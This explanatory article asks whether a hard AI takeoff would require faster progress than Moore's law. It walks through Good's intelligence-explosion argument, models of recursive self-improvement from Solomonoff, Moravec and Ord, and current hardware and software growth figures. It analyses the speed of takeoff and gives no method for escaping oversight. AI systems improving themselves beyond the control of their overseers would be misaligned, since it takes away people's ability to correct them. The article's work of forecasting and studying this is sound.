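# Does a hard takeoff require progress faster than Moore's law?

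## Hard takeoff, Moore's law and recursive self-improvement

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less. Computers double in power about every two years. At that pace, they gain about 19 percent in six months and take twenty years to improve a thousandfold. For AI to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in a few months, either chips would have to improve much faster than they historically have, or most of the gain would have to come from something other than chips.

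Recent writers who take a hard takeoff seriously think it would come mainly from software. They imagine AI systems doing the research that produces better AI, with each improved version running on chips that companies have already installed. Whether this loop would speed up or slow to a stop depends largely on how fast AI improves as a researcher and how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find.

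### Takeoff and Moore's law

"Takeoff" is the passage from about human-level AI to superintelligence. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the online forum that hosted much of the debate, defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws the lines differently, with a fast takeoff taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Another LessWrong entry distinguishes hard from soft takeoffs only by speed, so a soft takeoff could reach the same level of intelligence. One benchmark for that level, from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

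Moore's law has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which Intel's *Press Kit* still uses, the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest when an integrated circuit held 50 components. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that this number had roughly doubled each year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the projection rested on five data points, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

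In its loose sense, Moore's law means steady exponential growth in computing power per dollar. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, says that people who buy computers care about computing, not transistors, while showing a graph by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of the calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In a text that Edge published, Kurzweil treats the shrinking transistor as only the fifth technology to sustain this growth, which would mean that the trend can continue beyond the transistor.

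Moore's law is not a law of nature in either sense. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry adopted it as a schedule and challenged its engineers to keep up. The two-year doubling therefore partly reflects how fast many human engineers can work together, and much of the later argument about takeoff starts from this observation.

### Good's argument

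The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic case for runaway improvement, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in the same year as Moore's article. Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Good states the argument in a few lines. With the intermediate steps that Chalmers supplies, it runs as follows.

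1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design something better than the best that humans can design, and so something better than itself.
5. The successor is a better designer again. The same reasoning applies to it, to its own successor, and so on.
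6. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 5 depends on an unstated assumption about how much each machine can improve on the last. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better successor, but even if the series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

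Chalmers also says an explosion could fail to happen if intelligence has a ceiling or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to that word. In their models, an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of some other input, such as human labour or data, limits the loop.

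The argument can work with weaker assumptions than Good's. Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps (a hundred, say) to reach superintelligence. It could also be about programming ability instead of general intelligence, provided that better programmers can build better programmers and that other abilities improve along with programming. A company could check this version more easily, because an AI's coding ability is far easier to measure than its intelligence.

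No version of the argument establishes how fast the explosion would be, so someone could accept everything Good wrote and still expect it to take thirty years. In Chalmers's version, far superhuman AI follows "soon after" slightly superhuman AI, which he takes to mean "within decades". He is being deliberately cautious and would not think "within years" unreasonable, but either would make a soft takeoff. To argue for quicker steps, he has to add the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

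### How AI can improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing some or all of the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a leading advocate of the hard-takeoff view, popularised the term in the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he used it fairly narrowly, for improvements that expand a system's capacity to improve. A chess program that only gets better at chess would not qualify. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, whether humans do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether the loop fizzles out or leads to an explosion. The broad usage suits the present because AI and people share the work. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI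 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), but people still do a good deal of the rest.

AI can contribute to its own improvement in several ways. It can help engineers invent faster ways of making chips, or design better chips for existing factories. It can find training methods that reach a given skill sooner, or a higher skill at the same cost. It can write practice problems and other data to train its successor. It can adjust its own weights, the numbers set during training, or improve its harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Chan and colleagues add that AI could manage research projects better.

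Compute is the computing power available for training AI, running it and testing research ideas. It grows when chips improve or when companies buy more of them. Software progress is the improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools on the same chips. A large part of it is improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the saving applies to running AI, the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.

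Software improvements also reach AI research sooner than hardware improvements. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically has to wait for years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. A better harness only has to be copied, while a better way of making chips requires new factory machines, months of production, and buildings and power for the finished chips. The gap narrows when a software idea requires training a large new model from scratch, which can take three months or more, but several such training runs still fit within one doubling period of Moore's law.

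### Kinds of growth

A self-improvement loop can run quickly without accelerating. The table below shows how four quantities grow, each starting at 1 and reaching 2 after two years.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 every two years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential (doubles every two years) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Doubly exponential (each two-year period contains twice as many doublings as the one before) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
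| Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the one before) | 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – |

Moore's law is the exponential row, in which the doubling time stays constant. Growth in the two rows below it is "faster than exponential", meaning that the doubling time shrinks. The singular quantity reaches 4 at year three and 8 at three and a half, and passes every finite number before year four. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, obtained this pattern in 1985 by supposing that AI does the work behind Moore's law. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with singular growth must stop matching reality before it reaches infinity, though it may describe a long period of growth until then. All four rows have the same values at the start and at year two, so measurements at only those two times could not distinguish them.

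Most recent models choose between these kinds of growth with one short equation:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the AI's present ability, or its efficiency, *k* is a constant, and *p* expresses how strongly present ability feeds back into further improvement. If *p* is 0, ability does not affect the rate of improvement, and growth is linear. If *p* is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If *p* is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the rate, and growth is singular. (The singular row in the table has *p* = 2.) Ord criticizes the standard equation for omitting doubly exponential growth, which is faster than growth at *p* = 1 but slower than growth at any *p* above 1.

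Cunningham and colleagues also set the threshold at 1. Above it, AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds human researchers or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A lasting acceleration of this kind driven by software alone is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

A hard takeoff does not strictly require acceleration. If far superhuman ability were ten doublings above human level, exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 18 days would reach it in six months. Accelerating growth whose first doubling took a decade would look like a soft takeoff for a long time. Acceleration matters because AI progress today is much slower than a doubling every 18 days, so the doubling time would have to shorten for a hard takeoff to occur.

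### Extending the curve, or asking who draws it

Many early forecasters estimated the computing power of a human brain, then extrapolated hardware trends to find the year when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and concluded that the necessary computing power would be available before 2010. In 1996, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the date and the method. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide because he saw finding the right algorithms as the main obstacle to AI. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, likewise suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem". Human-level AI may require cheap computing, but we can't tell when someone will work out how to build it from the date when computing becomes cheap enough.

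Moore's law is an even worse guide to progress after superintelligence arrives. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, retells a partly hypothetical argument in which Kurzweil expects Moore's law to keep its pace even then. Yudkowsky asks him whether minds that run a million times as fast as human ones, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit the pace, since faster designers do not make a factory run proportionally faster. But the objection to Kurzweil stands, because the historical doubling time depended on human researchers, and a forecaster who replaces them with much faster minds cannot simply assume that it will stay the same.

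The prospect of AI doing the research does not automatically favour a hard takeoff. Moore's law has taken ever more labour and capital to sustain, as Ord points out, so harder problems may offset part of the advantage of faster researchers. The technologist Ramez Naam has raised a similar objection about intelligence itself.

The best-known dispute began in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades through many separate inventions, as industrialisation did, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff, though he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. His main argument is that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will arrive before AI which is great at it. The newest disagreement is again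 about chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes one camp that expects AI systems doing research to set off an explosion through software alone. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually have to be tested in large experiments, so more researchers are of little use without more compute.

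## What "faster than Moore's law" means, and how fast AI improves now

The argument about chips is hard to judge because people use "faster than Moore's law" to make three different claims about what a hard takeoff requires. The first is that AI's capability would have to grow faster than computing power historically has. The second is that chips would have to improve faster than before. The third is that research would have to become more productive, so that an hour of work on AI yields a larger improvement than it used to. A hard takeoff does require capability to grow that fast, but it could happen while chips improved at their usual pace and research became steadily less productive.

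### A thousandfold gain in one year

Suppose again that far superhuman AI is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, beyond human-level AI, though nobody knows the true distance. At the pace of Moore's law, ten doublings would take twenty years. A one-year takeoff would need a doubling about every five weeks, which is twenty times as fast. Even if the gap were only five doublings, or 32-fold, Moore's law would take ten years, and a one-year takeoff would need a doubling about every ten weeks.

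Moore's law adds 41 percent in a year, so if a one-year takeoff covers a larger gap than that, capability must grow faster than Moore's law. If "far superhuman" means as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse, the gap is surely larger than 41 percent on any reasonable scale.

A hard takeoff, as defined, could happen without computing power growing faster than Moore's law. If an AI needed only 40 percent more computing power to get from the first level of capability to the second, it could make that jump within a year at the pace of Moore's law. But the thousandfold calculation assumes that the two levels are many doublings apart in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

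### Why chips need not speed up

Chips are only one source of effective compute. In the one-year example, chips that kept to Moore's law would supply half a doubling, a factor of 1.41. Software would have to supply the other nine and a half doublings, a factor of about 700, or the whole thousandfold if no new chips arrived. There is serious doubt about whether software can improve that much on the same chips, but it wouldn't require chip progress to accelerate. A developer can also increase its compute by buying more chips of an existing type.

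### Why research need not become more productive

The rising cost of sustaining Moore's law shows that progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. An automated research effort could grow much faster than a human one. Suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes 50 percent more work.

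If each doubling doubles the number of researchers and makes the next doubling 1.5 times as much work, each takes three quarters as long as the one before. The second takes about ten weeks, the tenth takes about a week, and all ten take a little over eleven months. The tenth needs 38 times as much work as the first, so a unit of research effort yields far less by the end. This is still a hard takeoff, because the number of researchers has grown 512-fold by then. If each doubling instead made the next one 2.5 times as much work, each would take longer than the last, and ten would take more than eight years.

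A standard equation from the economics of growth expresses the same contest. It appears in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent *λ* measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress accelerates if and only if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*.

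As long as *β* is positive, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as the software gets better, however far *r* is above 1. *r* is about 1.7 in the example where each doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last, and about 0.76 in the example where it takes 2.5 times as much.

### Current growth rates

Most of the current hardware figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) For software, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast training has become more efficient, and *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) does the same for inference. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures capability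 by the length of task that AI can complete, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the trend in that length.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten doublings at this rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 24 months | 20 years | Intel |
| Computing power per dollar, AI chips | 1.5× | 20 months | 17 years | Epoch AI |
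| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 4.5 years | Li |
| Training efficiency | 2.8× | 8 months | 6.7 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Efficiency of running a model at a fixed score | 3× | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | Gundlach and colleagues |
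| Time horizon (length of task AI completes half the time) | 3.3× to 8× | 4 to 7 months | 3.3 to 5.8 years | Tadepalli |

Only computing power per dollar grows at roughly the pace of Moore's law. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using lower-precision numbers. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, computing power per dollar grew about 49 percent a year. The uncertainty range for its doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the two years of Moore's law.

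Whether today's chips beat Moore's law also depends on which version of the law one uses. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy puts the historical growth of computing power at 60 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. By that standard, AI chips are now improving slightly more slowly than computers used to. A comparison over a longer period gives much the same rate as the recent one. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is roughly one doubling every 1.7 years.

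Growth rates over short periods can mislead, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that chips were improving much faster than Moore's law. Real workloads may also run much slower than a chip's specified peak performance because of memory, networking or software.

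The computing power of all AI chips sold grows faster than performance per dollar because companies keep buying more chips. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into its equivalent in H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing how many 8-bit operations the two can perform. Most manufacturers don't publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from their reported revenue. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time at nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when the computing power sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown since then, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

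Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The two can differ because a language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chips must read the model's weights from memory and often pass data to one another. A chip with faster memory can therefore run more agents even if it performs no more operations per second. The index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) accounts for memory and the links between chips. One year of growth is weaker evidence of a trend than the longer series in the table, but the 4.6-fold figure matters for takeoff because capacity to run agents is a better measure than raw computing power of how many AI researchers the world's chips could run.

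### Measuring capability

METR's time horizon allows the most direct comparison between AI's capability and Moore's law. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, its time horizon is two hours. The time horizon doubles every four to seven months, so by this measure AI's capability is already improving three to six times as fast as Moore's law.

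A thousandfold gain in time horizon may mean little by itself. Ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold, would take an AI from a horizon of one working day to about four working years. That would be remarkable, but people also complete four-year projects, and an AI that succeeded at half of them would not obviously be far beyond human level. A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, which is only loosely related to how intelligent a system has to be to do it.

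Other measures of capability don't have a doubling time. In chess, for example, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent, whether the two are beginners or champions. Only the difference between ratings matters, so a rating of 3,000 is not "twice" a rating of 1,500. Princeton CITP points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

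Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, behaves similarly. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Even so, AI's progress looks like a straight line on this index and like exponential growth on METR's scale. A claim that capability is growing "exponentially" therefore means little unless the scale is specified, a problem that claims about computing power or cost don't have.

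### Why estimates of software progress differ

Estimates of software progress vary far more than estimates of hardware progress. Tadepalli finds that published rates of efficiency improvement differ by an order of magnitude, and that this uncertainty matters more than any other in his model of whether software alone could set off an explosion. The yearly factor somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because efficiency that triples each year doubles every 7.6 months and efficiency that grows thirtyfold each year doubles every 2.4 months, which is about a threefold difference. Even so, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after about sixteen months at the faster rate, but only after a little over four years at the slower one.

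Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much training compute was needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. The amount halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Other studies measure how many examples or how much practice a system needs to learn. An automated research effort depends most directly on a third quantity, the compute needed to run a researcher of a given ability. Epoch AI warns that data on training or on learning from fewer examples do not exactly match this quantity, and there is no reason to expect all three to improve at the same rate.

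Price data are easier to find than compute data, but prices also fall for reasons unrelated to better software. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a later report that found no other transformative technology has become cheaper this quickly at a given level of performance. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, and part from competition that forces sellers to accept smaller profits.

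Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models with public weights, because competition between companies offering the same model keeps its price close to cost. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better software. This is probably a fairer measure of software progress than the raw price decline, but it depends on how well open models represent the best private ones.

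The measured rate of improvement also depends on the performance level chosen. The first model to reach a difficult score is often large and expensive, and developers soon train smaller models to imitate it. The cost of reaching that score then falls quickly, even if the cost of reaching a score that models first achieved years ago is falling slowly. Developers can also train a small model to do well on a particular benchmark without making it equally good at other work, which makes efficiency appear to improve faster than it has. Prices per word of output can also overstate progress, because models now write much more before they reach an answer. Some software gains appear only at large scale, so small experiments and large training runs can give different estimates for the same improvement.

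Better records would settle some of this. Researchers have such records for the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed change and publish the gain in playing strength, but this is rare. For most other software, Epoch AI found only an average rate of improvement over several years. AI companies know how much compute their training runs and experiments use, but they publish few of these figures. Occasional disclosures suggest that larger training runs don't explain all of the recent progress. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) relays a statement that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary, used about five times that amount. The comparison is weak evidence, since "most" may leave out Anthropic's strongest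 model.

### How much growth comes from money

The compute available to AI companies grows several times as fast as Moore's law, mainly because they spend several times as much. The table below splits the growth in compute into growth in spending and growth in computing power per dollar. The last column shows the share of the doublings that came from spending. The first three rows combine Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chips with known prices, and the other rows use growth rates from two Epoch AI sources.

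| What grew | Compute | Spending | Compute per dollar | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40× | 16× | 2.5× | 75% |
| – early 2023 to early 2024 | 6.1× | 5.9× | 1.0× | 98% |
| – early 2024 to late 2025 | 6.6× | 2.7× | 2.5× | 52% |
| Leading training runs, per year since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 69% |

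Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth over the whole period. Almost all of the growth in the first year came from the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. After Blackwell reached the market, better chips accounted for about half of the growth.

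OpenAI's electricity use shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power rose about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The power capacity of its data centres rose between nine- and tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computing power per watt therefore less than doubled, and the rest of the growth came from running more chips. Anthropic has increased its spending even faster. According to Epoch AI, it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

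Companies cannot keep this up for long. Another sixteenfold rise would bring chip spending to almost a trillion dollars a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that current investment in AI, including buildings and other equipment, is nearly a trillion dollars a year. New spending is also slow to take effect. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that started one at the beginning of a six-month takeoff would not finish it before the takeoff ended.

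A company could get more compute sooner by moving chips from serving customers to research, or by renting chips that others already run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so there may be a lot to rent. This would raise one company's compute by a large factor, perhaps within weeks, but only once. If a hard takeoff needs many doublings in a few months, most of them will have to come from software.

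### Faster than Moore's law, without a takeoff

Training compute has already passed the thousandfold mark. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while Moore's law would have produced about an eightfold gain in those six years. Software has improved too. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. That is almost four doublings a year, compared with one every two years under Moore's law. At fifteenfold a year, a thousandfold gain takes about two and a half years. AI has become much more capable since 2020, but it has not gone from human level to far beyond it within months. Growth several times as fast as Moore's law is therefore not enough to produce a hard takeoff.

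Some quantities have changed as fast as in the one-year example, doubling or halving about every five weeks. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 900-fold in a year. That made an existing ability much cheaper but didn't create a more capable system. According to Epoch AI, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. But use can grow quickly from a low base because people change how they work, and it doesn't measure how much more research gets done.

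By a rough calculation, a one-year takeoff would require software to progress more than five times as fast as it does now. Suppose again that far superhuman AI requires a thousand times the effective compute of human-level AI, and that the compute available for the work keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. Software would then have to become about 385 times as efficient within the year. That is 8.6 doublings, compared with 1.6 if efficiency grows threefold a year, as assumed here. A six-month takeoff would require software to progress almost twelve times as fast as it does now. These figures are uncertain because the present rate of software progress is uncertain. If efficiency already grows tenfold a year, a one-year takeoff would require a speed-up of only about two and a half times.

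## What happens when AI does the research behind Moore's law

One early explanation of how progress could speed up so much is that AI could take over chip research. Human engineers have kept Moore's law going while thinking at human speed. If AI did their work and ran on the chips it designed, each generation of chips would let it think faster and design the next one sooner. Chips would then improve much faster than Moore's law in calendar time, even if the same amount of research produced no more progress than it does now.

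### Researchers who run on their own chips

Suppose that AIs designing chips take two years to double chip speed, as human engineers do. They then run on the new chips and think twice as fast. The second doubling requires the same amount of thinking, so it takes one year.

| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Research time | Calendar time | Calendar time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
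| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 2 years | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 4th | 8× | 2 years | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 10th | 512× | 2 years | 1.4 days | 4 years, less 1.4 days |

The calendar times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, at which point the chips would become infinitely fast. Ten doublings take the researchers twenty years by their own clock, which is the pace of Moore's law. On the calendar, the same thousandfold gain takes just under four years, and the last seven doublings, a 128-fold gain, all fall within the final six months. A hard takeoff therefore doesn't require research that outpaces Moore's law, provided that the researchers themselves speed up.

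Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, gives the same example with a first doubling of 18 months. He points out that we cannot learn from history whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on research time, because human brains run at a constant speed and the two have so far passed at the same rate. He favors research time because engineers, not the passing of years, improve chips. On his view, if chip progress stalled for ten years of research time while the researchers ran 64 times as fast as people, the stall would last about eight weeks on the calendar.

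Solomonoff had already worked out a fuller version, in which cheaper computing adds researchers instead of speeding them up. The model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has two equations:

yearly increase in *c* = *R* × *x*

growth rate of *x* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the amount spent each year on AI researchers. With the constant 0.173, the price of computing halves every four years if *c* stays at 1, which is slower than Moore's law. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, *c* is 2 and the price halves every two years. Cheaper computing buys more AI researchers, who make computing cheaper still, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date, however small the spending is.

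If one year's spending at the starting prices would buy an artificial community as large as the human one (*R* = 1), the infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it comes after 21.5, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount. Solving the equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

Solomonoff based his forecast on the middle case. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and would become a thousand times cheaper in forty years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million, and he imagined someone spending $10 million a year on them. With that budget, his equations describe a soft takeoff that turns hard at the end. The community takes over five years to double and almost ten to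 reach ten times its original size, but only about one more to reach a hundred times. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

Both versions depend on strong assumptions:

1. Research is the only thing that limits chip progress. Experiments, factory machines and construction all have to speed up along with the researchers.
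2. Every doubling takes the same amount of research. In practice, Moore's law has needed more and more researchers.
3. Better chips make the researchers proportionally faster or more numerous, and the thousandth researcher contributes as much as the first.
4. Researchers can use the improved chips immediately.
5. Chips remain far from any physical limit.

The first assumption fails before the others. No factory could deliver a new generation of chips in 1.4 days, and if manufacturing alone takes three months, the example breaks down after about four doublings. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero.

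Solomonoff worried most about the last assumption. He noted that computing had become cheaper only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He also expected faster progress than the third assumption implies. He thought a machine with ten times the processing capacity would do much more than ten times the science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to explain things to one another in words. Economists usually assume the opposite in their equation for research, with *λ* below 1.

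### How weak the loop can be

The second assumption, that each doubling takes the same amount of research, looks like the weakest part of the argument, because chips have become harder to improve. But Moravec found that the infinity does not depend on this assumption. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers as producing knowledge that makes computers faster. In the paper's first model, each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, as in the two-year example. Moravec thought this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation.

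He then supposed that computing power grows only as the square of knowledge. Each doubling of computing power then takes 41 percent more new knowledge than the one before. But computers also produce knowledge twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and computing power still becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth slows to an ordinary exponential only if computing power is proportional to knowledge, because each doubling then takes twice as much new knowledge as the last, which cancels the computers' higher speed.

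In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec reduced the model to the standard equation with the exponent *p*. He was surprised that any *p* above 1 produces an infinity, but also noticed that the infinity comes later as *p* approaches 1. The table below applies his solution to a first doubling of two years.

| *p* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth | Infinity after |
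|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 20 years | 2 years | never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% less | 19.4 years | 23 months | 290 years |
| 1.1 | 7% less | 14.9 years | 13 months | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less | 6.6 years | 1 month | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 50% less | 4.0 years | 1.4 days | 4 years |

The table only partly supports the hard takeoff that Moravec's result is often taken to favour. At *p* = 1.1, growth becomes infinite in finite time, but a thousandfold gain still takes fifteen years. Growth over the next few years depends less on whether a model has an infinity than on how far *p* is above 1 and how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling took three months instead of two years, every time in the table would be an eighth as long, and at *p* = 1.5 the thousandfold gain would take about ten months.

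Ord counts Kurzweil among the early modellers, with Solomonoff and Moravec, but Kurzweil preferred a model in which growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. In his model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, which by itself would give exponential growth. Society's spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the combined growth is doubly exponential. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of knowledge halves, but it never reaches zero. Much of the acceleration therefore comes from rising investment, which cannot double for ever, and less from a feedback loop that would keep accelerating on a fixed budget.

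Moravec's equations also allow doubly exponential growth, but only in a narrow range of cases. It occurs when the rate of improvement is *x* × (1 + log *x*). If the logarithmic factor is squared, *x* again reaches infinity in a finite time.

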